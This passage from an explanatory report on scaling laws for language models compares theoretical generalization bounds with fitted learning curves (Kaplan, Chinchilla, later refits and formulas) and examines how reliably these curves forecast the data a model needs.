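Developers who scale up a model usually increase the training text as well, so Finzi and colleagues calculated how the guarantee changes when the ratio stays at the Chinchilla value of about 20 tokens per parameter. They also proved a sharper inequality, which uses the fact that a good model's penalties vary little around their expected values. The leading term of their bound grows in proportion to the model's compressed size per token, rather than to the square root of that quantity as in the older bound, which is better when the quantity is small.

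If q is the number of bits kept per parameter, the compressed size per token in nats is about

C = (N/D)·q·ln 2

and the bound, for a vocabulary of V tokens, is

generalization gap ≤ C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + rounding loss

Σ measures how much the penalties vary, √(2C) is what smoothing adds to the bound, and the last term is the loss added by rounding the parameters. Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with q = 3 and a vocabulary of 50,000. C is then about 0.1, and the four terms together limit the gap to 1.8 nats, for a model whose training loss is about 2. The older square-root formula, with the 15.4-nat range used above, gives a limit of about 3.5 nats.

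For the experiment they used Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters whose training text and intermediate checkpoints are public. For each size they took the checkpoint closest to 20 tokens per parameter and rounded its weights to four bits. Rounding did not work for the 12-billion-parameter model, so they dropped it, and they interpolated the values for the two smallest models. Both the bound and the measured loss fell as the models grew.

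Much of the bound, however, cannot fall with scale, because the terms C·ln V and √(2C) depend only on the vocabulary, the bits per parameter and the tokens per parameter. At four bits they add up to about 2.0 nats for a model of any size, so the improvement had to come from the training loss and the two smaller terms.

Solving the same formula for the amount of text, even without the two smaller terms and with only three bits per parameter, gives about 34 tokens per parameter to guarantee a gap of at most 1 nat. Guaranteeing 0.1 nats takes about 800, forty times the Chinchilla ratio of 20, at which the gap is already tiny in practice. This is much better than the VC calculation, but a developer who treated it as a data requirement would still collect far too much text.

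### A guarantee that borrows its exponent

To obtain a guarantee that keeps tightening with scale, Finzi and colleagues replaced the parameter count with an estimate of how much information the model has absorbed. The estimate is based on a way to send someone the training text, in which the sender compresses each token using the model as it stands at that point in training. The receiver starts from the same untrained model and trains it on each token as it arrives, and so ends up with both the text and the finished model. The message is longer than it would be if the finished model had compressed every token. The extra length is approximately an upper limit on the information in the model, and it equals the area between the loss curve during training and its final level.

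If the loss falls as A·k^(−b) after k tokens, that area after D tokens is

(b/(1 − b))·A·D^(1−b)

The information in the model therefore grows more slowly than the amount of training text, and the complexity per token, C, falls as D^(−b). With a fitted exponent of b = 0.37, the information grows as D^0.63. Measured directly on the Pythia checkpoints, it grew roughly as the square root of model size. Counting bits per parameter gives the tighter bound for models of Pythia's size, but the bound based on information becomes tighter somewhere around 20 to 30 billion parameters. Beyond that size, the guaranteed gap shrinks as D^(−b/2). Finzi and colleagues suspect that a better treatment of smoothing would improve this to D^(−b).

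The exponent in this scaling law is the exponent of the learning curve, which Finzi and colleagues took from experiments, so it is an input to the guarantee. The bound also remains loose. With b = 0.37, C is 0.59 times the part of the loss that more data would remove, and multiplying by ln V makes the first term of the bound more than six times that part. They acknowledge that the argument gives evidence that complexity is low but doesn't explain why.

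An older study of image classifiers, *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020), has the same structure. Apart from small terms, its PAC-Bayes bound on the error is ln(1/P(S))/m, where P(S) is the probability that a network with random parameters labels the whole training set S correctly. Each added example raises ln(1/P(S)) by roughly the current error, so ln(1/P(S)) is roughly the sum of the errors along the learning curve. If the error falls as m^(−b), the bound does too. Under an extra assumption about the variance, the bound is 1/(1 − b) times the error, so a bound of twice the true error implies b = 0.5.

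Valle-Pérez and Louis tested this on 19 architectures and five image datasets, each reduced to two classes. The measured exponents clustered by dataset, with a smaller effect of architecture, and correlated well with the exponents of the bounds. The absolute values were somewhat off, probably because of the approximation used to calculate P(S). That approximation treats the network as infinitely wide and needs no trained network, so this is the only bound here that a developer could calculate before training. The calculation still needs the labelled examples, however, and it took so much computation that Valle-Pérez and Louis omitted several architectures at larger training sets. They did not test the bound on text.

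### From the complexity of data to a power law

Both results take the power law as given. Dziugaite and Roy (2025), in *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, derive one. They measure the complexity of a dataset by the size of the smallest network, the "teacher", that achieves a given risk ε on it, and write this size as C(ε). In a simplified version of their theorem, a learner with n examples has a risk of at most about

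ε + √(ε·C(ε)/n)

for whichever ε makes the sum smallest. A small ε requires a large teacher, which takes many examples to learn.

If the teacher's size grows as ε^(−p), the sum is smallest, up to a constant, when its two terms are equal. Then ε^(p+1) = 1/n, so the risk is of order n^(−1/(p+1)) and the data exponent is b = 1/(p + 1). An exponent of 0.2 corresponds to p = 4, so halving the risk would take a teacher 16 times as large. If the teacher's size grows only as a power of ln(1/ε), the risk falls as 1/n. If the size grows exponentially in some power of 1/ε, the risk falls only logarithmically.

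Forecasting with this result requires knowing C(ε) for web text. The obvious way to find it is to train networks of many sizes on plenty of text, which is the kind of experiment the theory would replace. Dziugaite and Roy instead use learning curves as evidence about the data's complexity. If the measured risk falls more slowly than n^(−1/(p+1)), the complexity cannot be as low as ε^(−p). Other theories calculate the exponent from the statistics of language itself.

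Their learner is also an idealization. It draws a network at random, with higher probability for networks that have low training loss, whereas real training follows gradients. This procedure resembles gradient descent with added noise, and it gave non-vacuous bounds for handwritten digits, but it is quite different from a production training run.

### Why a small gap does not forecast the loss

Valle-Pérez and Louis trained their networks to zero error on the training images. The generalization gap therefore equaled the test error, so a bound on the gap was also a bound on the test error.

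Pretraining on fresh text is nearly the opposite case. A model that reads each document once predicts every token before learning from it, so the loss recorded during training is already a loss on unseen text. The finished model does slightly better on text it has read than on new text. Finzi and colleagues describe this gap as extremely small in models that make few passes over their data, so almost all of the excess loss is in the training loss.

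Suppose one run has a training loss of 2.40 nats and a test loss of 2.41, and a second run, with ten times the text and a larger model, has losses of 2.10 and 2.105. A guarantee that the gap between training and test loss is below 0.02 nats would be true of both runs and far tighter than any that theorists have proved, but it would not help predict the 0.3 nats gained from the extra text and parameters. This gap differs from the estimation error of the first section because a model trained on too little text predicts badly on both its training text and new text.

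The bounds also can't be computed until training is finished, which is too late for a forecast. The formulas of Lotfi and colleagues and of Finzi and colleagues require the training loss and compressed size of the finished model. By then, a developer can measure the loss directly, and much more precisely, on a sample of held-out text.

A gap bound could help a forecast by guaranteeing that overfitting will not bend the curve at larger scale. For that, as Finzi and colleagues point out, the gap must shrink at least as fast as the rest of the excess loss. The rate they derive, D^(−b/2), is slower than the learning curve's D^(−b), so the guarantee falls short. The conjectured rate of D^(−b) would be just fast enough. Neither rate would explain why the training loss falls as it does, which Finzi and colleagues leave open.

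## Learning curves fitted to training experiments

The guarantees in the previous section mostly bound the gap between training loss and test loss. A learning curve tracks the loss itself, so it is a more direct guide to how much the loss would fall with more text.

### How researchers measure a curve

Researchers keep the training recipe fixed and vary the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Each combination of N and D needs its own training run because most recipes gradually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, so a model makes its finest adjustments at the end. The loss halfway through a long run is therefore higher than the final loss of a run planned for half the length. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that performance clearly dropped when the learning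 rate schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

Training a model on little text for its size helps to separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of model size, though such a run can look like a poor use of computation. For example, Marin's open model *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* has 6.7 billion parameters but trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter. It belongs to a suite that the Marin team trained at budgets from 3×10^18 to 10^23 operations, using the smaller models to predict the larger ones.

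The last step is to choose a formula and adjust its constants until it matches the measured losses. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues "arguably the most popular" choice. This formula, introduced in the first section, is E + K·N^(−a) + A·D^(−b), the sum of a floor, a model term and a data term. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) warns that the result depends on the starting values of the search. The next section describes how fitting can go wrong.

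### Handwritten digits, 1993

In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues wanted to know in advance whether it was worth taking three weeks to train a new neural network for reading handwritten digits on all 60,000 of their examples.

Their method used the training error as well as the test error. A classifier trained on few examples fits them too well, so its training error is below the floor and its test error is above it. As the data grow, the two errors approach the floor from opposite sides. If they are always equally far from it, the floor is their average, so a test error of 3% and a training error of 1% would give a floor of 2%. The difference between the two errors is then a pure power law, and its slope on logarithmic axes gives the exponent.

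Using three measurements with up to 12,000 training digits, Cortes and colleagues predicted that with 60,000 the new network would make fewer than half as many errors as the old one. They then trained on all 60,000, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

They cited theory that put the exponent between 0.5 and 1, and their measurements fell in that range. The exponent was also smaller for tasks with a higher floor, and they knew of no theory that explained this.

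When a language model is trained on its text only once, its training loss and test loss are almost equal, so their average gives no information about the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Researchers have to infer the floor from the way the learning curve bends, which is much harder to see.

### Exponents by task, 2017

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu applied the idea to four fields in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), using about 50 years of GPU time. They shuffled each training set and cut it into portions that roughly doubled in size, starting at about 0.1% of the full set. For each portion, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on a fixed validation set. The best results at each data size form what they call a composite learning curve, in which the model grows with the data.

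| Task | Measure of error | Data exponent b | Cut in error from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 to 0.070 | 5% |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 | 6% |
| Translating German to English | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 8% |
| Recognizing speech | Wrong characters | 0.30 | 19% |
| Classifying images | Wrong first guess | 0.309 | 19% |
| Classifying images | Loss | 0.350 | 22% |

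Language models had the flattest learning curves. Taken literally, an exponent of 0.066 means that halving a word model's loss takes about 36,000 times as much text. The exponent also depends on how error is measured. For an image classifier, it rose from 0.309 when only the first guess counted to 0.488 when the right answer could be anywhere in the top five.

Changing the architecture or the optimizer hardly affected the exponent. Two quite different types of word-level recurrent network, which read text one token at a time, had almost the same exponent. Replacing the optimizer of the character-level models lowered their loss by about 5% at every data size but left the exponent nearly unchanged. With b = 0.095, getting the same reduction from more data alone would take about 1.7 times as much text.

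Viering and Loog's complaint about untried formulas applies here too. They also object that Hestness and colleagues did not analyse the quality of the fit and had to tune the settings heavily at each data size to obtain a straight line. Hestness and colleagues were open about the tuning. When their word models began to drift off the line at 10% of the corpus, they took this as a sign of poor settings, and larger batches and higher learning rates closed much of the gap. They were probably right about the settings, but tuning hardest where the results leave the line will produce a straighter line.

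Their translation experiments also show how much the exponent depends on the procedure. For two models of fixed size, a power law plus a constant fitted to within 0.6%, with an exponent of 0.36 for the model with 17 million parameters and 0.30 for the one with 48 million. When the model grew with the data and the formula had no constant, the exponent for the same task was 0.128.

### A power law with no floor, 2020

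Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, brought the method to transformers. Most of them worked at OpenAI. Their text was WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with about 23 billion tokens. To measure the effect of text they trained one design, with about 700 million parameters, on subsets of different sizes, the smallest of about 22 million tokens. Each run went over its subset repeatedly and stopped when the test loss no longer fell. The losses fitted

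L(D) = (5.4×10^13 / D)^0.095

which gives 2.09 nats at 23 billion tokens and cuts the loss by 6% with each doubling. The formula has no floor. It gives 1 nat at 54 trillion tokens and keeps falling towards zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that this could not continue, since text is not fully predictable, but they saw no sign of flattening within their range.

They also fitted a formula for N and D together:

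L(N, D) = [ (6.4×10^13 / N)^0.74 + 1.8×10^13 / D ]^0.103

If the model is so large that the first term vanishes, the loss falls as D grows, with an exponent of 0.103. If the model size is fixed and the text is plentiful, the penalty for having limited text shrinks as 1/D, an exponent of 1. Kaplan and colleagues chose the formula partly for this property, reasoning that overfitting comes from random variation in the sample and that the resulting error should fall as 1/D once D is large. They called the argument speculative and said they would not have trusted it without the data. The fit was excellent except on the smallest subset, of about 20 million tokens.

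According to the formula, a model with N parameters needs at least 5,000·N^0.74 tokens to keep the overfitting penalty within about 0.02 nats, the estimated variation between random seeds. That is about 23 billion tokens for a billion parameters. It would be about 4 trillion tokens for a trillion parameters, though that size is far beyond the experiments.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommends putting most of a growing computing budget into larger models and increasing the training text only as the 0.27 power of the computation. A hundred times the computation would then call for 3.5 times as much text.

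### A power law with a floor, 2022

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, reached a different answer. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Every run went through less than one full pass of the text, so nearly all the tokens were new to the model, and the smoothed training loss could stand in for the test loss. The fit was

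L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term, 1.69 nats, is the estimated loss floor. Two other methods, which did not use this formula, gave similar estimates of how to divide a computing budget between parameters and text. One of them compared models of many sizes at each of nine fixed amounts of computation to find the size with the lowest loss. Under all three methods, text and parameters should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of the computation, so a hundred times the computation calls for 10 to 12 times as much text. The fixed-computation method gave nearly the same balance on two other collections, one of web text and one of computer code.

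Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues mainly to the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models, so the losses they recorded early in a run were too high, and runs on little text looked worse than they were. Many of their models were also very small.

To test the new advice, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It compared Chinchilla with its earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The two runs used about the same computation. The fitted formula gives a loss of 1.99 nats for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's model term is 0.03 nats worse because it is smaller, but its data term is 0.09 better. On Wikipedia articles, the measured losses were 2.05 nats for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. This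 gain was slightly larger than predicted, but the articles are a different kind of text from the training mixture. Hoffmann and colleagues also cautioned that Chinchilla might have seen more of the test text, because it was trained on more of the web.

### Why 0.095 and 0.28 are not rival measurements

Kaplan's exponent of 0.095 is the slope of the whole loss, while Hoffmann's 0.28 is the slope of the part that remains after subtracting 1.69 nats for the floor and a further amount for the model's limited size. Comparing the two directly would therefore wrongly suggest that the return on text tripled between 2020 and 2022.

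In Hoffmann's formula, the slope of the whole loss is 0.28 times the data term's share of the loss. At 10 billion tokens, with a model of unlimited size, the data term is 0.65 nats out of 2.34, or 28%, so the slope is about 0.08. Both the share and the slope shrink as the amount of text grows.

| Training tokens | Kaplan's L(D), nats | Hoffmann's formula with an unlimited model, nats |
|---|---|---|
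| 10^9 | 2.82 | 2.93 |
| 2.3×10^10 | 2.09 | 2.21 |
| 10^12 | 1.46 | 1.87 |
| 10^13 | 1.17 | 1.78 |
| 10^14 | 0.94 | 1.74 |

In the first two rows the formulas differ by little more than 0.1 nats, although the two groups used different text and tokenized it differently. Between those rows the average slope of Hoffmann's formula is 0.09, close to Kaplan's 0.095, though the first row is below the 5 billion tokens at which Hoffmann's runs began. From 10^13 to 10^14 tokens, the slope of Hoffmann's formula is only 0.01.

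Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas nearly agree in the range where Kaplan and colleagues had data, but differ widely outside it. By about 220 billion tokens, Kaplan's formula gives a loss below the minimum that Hoffmann's formula allows.

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's experiments differ in what D counts as well as in the floor. In Kaplan's, D counts distinct tokens, which the model could read many times. In Hoffmann's, it counts tokens read once, so more text always means more training steps, and the runs cannot show which of the two lowers the loss. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the steps do. In their account, a language model's final operation, which converts scores into probabilities, makes the learning signal fade in a way that gives an exponent of one third for almost any text.

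They point out that Hoffmann's 0.28 and the 0.37 from a later refit are both near one third. They also fitted three families of models with the exponent fixed at one third, and the formula matched well. This shows that one third is compatible with the data, but it doesn't rule out 0.28. If they are right, training on the same text again could replace some of the new text. A later section examines this possibility.

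### A forecast from ten trillion tokens to a hundred trillion

Hoffmann's coefficients are enough for a complete forecast. Suppose a developer has a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10^13 tokens, which is 20 tokens per parameter. The data term is

410.7 / (10^13)^0.28 = 410.7 / 10^3.64 = 0.094 nats

The model term is 0.043 nats, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.043 + 0.094 = 1.827.

With 10^14 tokens, the data term is 410.7/10^3.92, or 0.049 nats, and the loss is 1.782. The tenfold increase in text from 10^13 tokens lowers the loss by 0.045 nats and raises the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens from 16.1% to 16.8%.

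The computation rises from 3×10^25 to 3×10^26 operations. If the developer also makes the model ten times larger, the loss falls to 1.759 nats, but the computation rises to 3×10^27.

By Hoffmann's formula, going from 10^13 to 10^14 tokens of text would lower the loss by 0.045 nats, and even an unlimited supply would lower it by only 0.094 nats, the full size of the data term at 10^13 tokens. A gain of 0.045 nats may still matter. The formula gives Chinchilla an advantage of only 0.057 nats over Gopher, yet Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions on a broad exam of academic subjects, and Gopher answered 60%.

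The table below gives the text needed to shrink the data term under the classical exponents and the fitted exponent. The last column starts from a data term of 0.094 nats at 10^13 tokens in every case.

| Data exponent b | Text needed to halve the data term | Text needed to quarter it | Data term at 10^14 tokens, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4 times | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 16 times | 0.030 |
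| 0.28 | 12 times | 141 times | 0.049 |

The longest runs in the sweep used 500 billion tokens, so the forecast extrapolates by a factor of 20 at 10^13 tokens and 200 at 10^14. The exponent is also uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication that partly reconstructed the original data, disputes the published confidence intervals. With its refitted exponent of 0.37, halving the data term takes 6.5 times as much text instead of 12 times.

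### Too pessimistic about the amount, too optimistic about the slope

Compared with the fitted curves, the worst-case bound from learning theory greatly overestimates how much text a model needs. The trillion-parameter transformer in the earlier worked example has a VC dimension of about 5.6×10^15 by the theorem of Yang and colleagues, so a guarantee requires far more text than any developer has. Hoffmann's formula, however, puts the data term below 0.08 nats at 2×10^13 tokens.

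The theoretical slope looks optimistic. Worst-case error falls as 1/n in the realizable case and as n^(−1/2) in the agnostic case, where n is the number of examples, and both rates are much steeper than the fitted D^(−0.28). Hoffmann and colleagues made a similar comparison with the theory of single-pass learning, where the standard rate is D^(−1/2). They noted that their exponent was well short of 1/2 and urged developers of future training methods to raise it.

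A third estimate comes from a 1993 result in classical statistics, described by Viering and Loog. It applies to a model with a fixed number of parameters N, fitted by maximum likelihood to n independent examples. For large n, the model's expected loss exceeds the best loss it could reach by N/(2n). This is an average for an actual distribution, not a worst case. For a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the excess is 0.025 nats, about a third of Hoffmann's data term.

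The table shows how many tokens each method requires for a trillion-parameter model to reach a given data-limited error.

| Target error | Hoffmann's data term | Classical formula, N/(2n) | Worst-case agnostic bound, d/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8×10^12 | 5×10^12 | 6×10^17 |
| 0.05 | 10^14 | 10^13 | 2×10^18 |
| 0.01 | 3×10^16 | 5×10^13 | 6×10^19 |

The columns are comparable only as orders of magnitude, because the first two estimates measure error in nats and the worst-case bound measures it as the fraction of wrong answers. The bound also counts independent examples as if they were tokens and has its constants set to one. Still, the worst-case requirement is 70,000 times the fitted one in the first row and about 2,000 times in the last. The classical formula is close to the fitted curve in the first row but requires 1/600 as much text in the last.

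The bound can be steeper than the measured learning curve without contradicting it, because it only sets an upper limit on error. At 2×10^13 tokens the bound in the agnostic case is √(5.6×10^15 / 2×10^13), or about 17. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound this high allows the real curve to have any slope. The bound falls faster than Hoffmann's data term, and the two would meet at around 10^24 tokens. If the trillion-parameter model kept its size that far, and training found its best setting, its curve would have to steepen there. The rates of 1/n and n^(−1/2) describe learners that have many more examples than their VC dimension, while a large language model has hundreds of times fewer examples than its VC dimension.

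The other reason is that the theorems assume a fixed class of models, whereas in practice larger models are trained on more text. The composite curves of Hestness and colleagues came from word models whose size grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the amount of data, D. If the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, the agnostic bound for these models shrinks no faster than D^(−0.15). Under the Chinchilla recipe it does not shrink at all, as the earlier table of VC dimensions showed. Each point on a composite curve also contains approximation error, which falls along the curve only because the models get larger.

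Model growth cannot fully explain the low exponents, though, because they stayed low for models of fixed size. In their translation experiment, Hestness and colleagues tried to match the theory's conditions by keeping model size constant, scoring the models by the kind of error the theory describes, and taking the median of several runs with different random seeds. The theory predicted an exponent of 0.5, but they measured 0.36 and 0.30. They could not ensure that the model class contained a perfect model, which they thought might explain part of the difference.

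Hestness and colleagues reviewed the theory and wrote that "we have yet to find straightforward bounds that explain our empirical results". Many of the bounds they reviewed assume either that some model in the class fits the data correctly or that the data far exceed the capacity of the class, and real applications usually meet neither condition. They suspected that the exponent comes from the structure of the problem. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues have since calculated the exponent for two collections of text from measurements of the text alone (*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, 2026).

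## How reliably fitted curves extrapolate

Hoffmann's formula predicts that increasing the training data from 10^13 to 10^14 tokens lowers the loss by 0.045 nats, but the longest run used to fit it had only 500 billion tokens. The best evidence on whether to trust such an extrapolation is how well fitted curves have predicted runs not used in the fit. Many forecasts of the loss have been within 1% of the measured value. For a loss of 2 nats, however, 1% is 0.02 nats, which may be as much as the entire gain from training on ten times as much text.

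### A second look at the Chinchilla data

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, of the research group Epoch AI, refitted Hoffmann's formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 245 of the original runs from a chart by reading the position and colour of each point, which gave the losses to within about 0.01. They then set aside five runs with very little text for their size, whose losses were unusually high, and fitted the rest:

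L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

For a model with 10 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, well inside the range of the data, the refit and the published formula differ by about 0.02 nats. For the model in the previous section's forecast, with 500 billion parameters and 10^13 tokens, the published formula gives a loss of 1.83 nats and the refit gives 1.90. Increasing the data from 10^13 to 10^14 tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.045 nats under the published formula and 0.021 under the refit.

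Part of the difference comes from rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded exponent was 0.2849, and using 0.28 instead inflates the data term by about 13% at 10^11 tokens. With the unrounded value, the gain from 10^13 to 10^14 tokens is 0.039 nats. The rest of the difference arose because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their runs instead of summing them. The result was so small that the fitting program stopped before finding the best constants, as one of them later confirmed.

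The same fault made the confidence intervals far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how model size should grow with computation. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, but the original sweep probably had fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes an independent re-extraction of the chart, which gave an interval about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the published width.

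The refitted constants imply an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, whereas the published constants imply about 70. The refit therefore supports the practical advice better than the original formula did. But at budgets of 10^26 operations or more, it is consistent with any optimum from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

Chinchilla's measured loss on Wikipedia articles is 0.08 nats lower than Gopher's. The published formula predicts a gap of 0.057 nats and the refit predicts 0.026, so the published formula is closer. This is a single comparison on one kind of text, so it can't settle which formula is better.

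### From a target loss back to an amount of text

A developer who wants to know how much text a model needs has to run the formula backwards. If the model is large enough to ignore the size term, moving from a loss of L₀ to a loss of L₁ multiplies the text by

r = ((L₀ − E) / (L₁ − E))^(1/b)

The predicted data requirement depends heavily on the loss floor. With Hoffmann's exponent of 0.28, reducing the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 nats takes about 4 times as much text if the floor is 1.69 and about 12 times as much if it is 1.8.

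Errors in the estimated data requirement grow as the target loss approaches the floor. Raising the floor by 0.01 nats increases the estimate by about 6% if the floor is 1.69 and by about 20% if it is 1.8. An error of 0.01 nats in the floor is too small to notice on a plot of the fit.

In a real fit, a higher floor comes with a larger exponent, because the curve has to fall more steeply to pass through the same points. The table applies the formula to the three fits of the Chinchilla data. The last fit includes the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded.

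| Fit | Floor E, nats | Data exponent b | Gain from 10^13 to 10^14 tokens, nats | Text needed to go from 2.0 to 1.9 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.69 | 0.28 | 0.045 | 4 times |
| Refit on 240 runs | 1.82 | 0.366 | 0.021 | 9 times |
| Refit on all 245 runs | 1.89 | 0.452 | 0.011 | 200 times |

Fitting all 245 runs gives an estimate of 200 times as much text, but leaving out five of them reduces it to 9 times. The estimate of 200 is so high because the target is only 0.01 nats above the fitted floor. The uncertainty is large even without those five runs. The standard error of the floor in the 240-run refit is 0.03 nats, and moving the floor by that much in either direction, with b fixed, gives estimates from 6 to 18 times as much text.

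An error in the exponent b matters less for the predicted loss. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that its effect grows with the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs. The standard error of b in the refit is 0.02. If b is off by that much and the curve is right at 500 billion tokens, the data term at 10^14 tokens is off by about 11%, or only 0.002 nats in the refit.

### When every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter

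Many teams train their pilot models at one ratio of tokens to parameters, often the Chinchilla ratio of 20, because they plan to train the final model at that ratio. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that such runs can hardly separate the effect of the amount of training text from the effect of model size.

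If every run has D = kN, Hoffmann's formula becomes

L = E + A·N^(−a) + B·k^(−b)·N^(−b)

Both terms now depend only on N. If a and b are equal, they merge into a single term, (A + B·k^(−a))·N^(−a), so the runs determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately.

Suppose that a and b are both 0.3 and k is 20, so that k^(−0.3) is 0.407. One fit has A = 400 and B = 1,000, and another has A = 600 and B = 509. The sum in brackets is 807 in both cases, so the two fits agree on every run at 20 tokens per parameter, whatever the size of the model. But if a model with 10 billion parameters is trained on ten times as much text, or 200 tokens per parameter, the first fit predicts that its loss will fall by 0.20 nats and the second predicts 0.10. A developer deciding whether to buy more text needs to know which prediction is right, and the pilot runs can't show this.

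In practice a and b differ slightly, so the ratio of the two terms changes with model size as N^(a−b). This helps the fit separate the two terms, but only a little. In Hoffmann's published fit the exponents differ by 0.06, so the ratio changes by only 18% over a fifteenfold range of model sizes.

Statisticians measure this weakness with a condition number. The error of a fit, plotted against A and B, forms a valley, and the condition number is the curvature across the valley divided by the curvature along it. When it is large, very different pairs of A and B can fit the data almost equally well. On a single ratio, the part of the B term that the A term can't reproduce is proportional to the gap between the exponents. Curvature along the valley depends on the square of that part, so the condition number grows as 1/(a − b)². Kricheli and colleagues calculate condition numbers between 1,000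 and 10,000 for Hoffmann's formula at the model sizes in their own experiments. They prove the same growth for three other formulas, including Kaplan's, which has a lower condition number because its exponents are further apart.

They tested the argument by training about 1,900 small models, with between 5 million and 77 million parameters, on five collections of text. One set of runs, the narrow design, used twelve ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other, the crossed design, combined ten model sizes with twelve amounts of text, so that size and text varied independently. They fitted four formulas to each set and compared the predictions on the same held-out runs. The crossed design predicted better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, with a typical error of 0.156, against 0.237 for the narrow design. The formulas had fitted the narrow design's own runs more closely, so choosing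 a design by closeness of fit would have favored the one that predicted worse.

The crossed design won 97.3% of the 1,500 comparisons, but these repeat the fitting 30 times on the same trained models. They amount to 50 separate cases, of which the crossed design won 49. Its advantage was also much larger on held-out runs away from the narrow band of ratios (98.7%) than on those along it (72.1%). In a small preliminary experiment at 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, which is closer to real practice, the crossed design won only 19 of 30. When Kricheli and colleagues drew equal-sized subsets from ten public collections of training runs, varied designs won about half the time. The algebra for a single ratio is sound, but it is still unclear whether varied ratios help much at a billion parameters or more.

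They also checked published work. Of 206 candidate designs, 24 fitted a formula in both N and D to runs that could be reconstructed. Eleven of these passed their test, which requires a condition number of at most 100. Of the 13 that failed, three used only one ratio. Most of the failures exceeded the limit by less than a factor of four, so their fits determined the division between text and size only weakly but were not useless. Hoffmann's sweep passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, so this problem doesn't explain the trouble with its published constants.

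This can be fixed with twenty runs, which pass the test when split evenly between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter. A developer who can train at only one ratio can still fit the merged term and forecast larger runs at that ratio, but can't use the fit to predict the effect of adding text without enlarging the model.

### Formulas in which size and text interact

Hoffmann's formula adds the effects of model size and text, so the return on more text is the same for a small model as for a large one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, found otherwise when they trained about 1,000 models, using roughly 3 million GPU hours. Their formula, Farseer, makes both the data exponent and its coefficient depend on N:

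L(N, D) = U(N) + B(N)·D^(−b(N))

Each of the three functions is the exponential of a power of N plus a constant, so the formula has nine constants where Hoffmann's has five. Li and colleagues fitted both formulas to smaller models and predicted six runs outside the fitted grid, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters. Farseer's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for Hoffmann's formula. This is an 81% reduction, not the 433% that Li and colleagues report.

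Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, working at Meta, got a similar benefit from one extra constant:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

If k is 1, the formula is the same as Hoffmann's. In their main fits k was between 0.31 and 0.45, so increasing model size and training text together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. They tested all three formulas on Li and colleagues' runs and on a new set of their own.

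| Held-out runs | Hoffmann's formula | Farseer | Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six runs outside the grid, tested by Li and colleagues | 2.68% | 0.50% | not tested |
| The 112 most expensive runs on Li's grid, tested by Videau and colleagues | 2.34% | 0.80% | 0.60% |
| Seven runs far outside Li's grid, tested by Videau and colleagues | 2.46% | 2.43% | 2.31% |
| Three runs far outside Videau's own grid | 5.17% | 3.98% | 0.70% |

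In the third row, the newer formulas have almost no advantage, and Farseer did much worse than in Li and colleagues' own test. Videau and colleagues tried several fitting programs, including Li's, and suspect that Farseer's nine constants make it harder to fit, in which case its accuracy depends on who does the fitting.

The choice of formula also changes the estimated floor. On Videau's runs, it is 1.75 nats with Hoffmann's formula and 1.14 with Skaling. Videau and colleagues explain that none of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is the floor. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), Hoffmann's formula and Farseer fit the same 117 runs on computer code to within about 1%, but Hoffmann's has a floor of 0.22 and Farseer has none.

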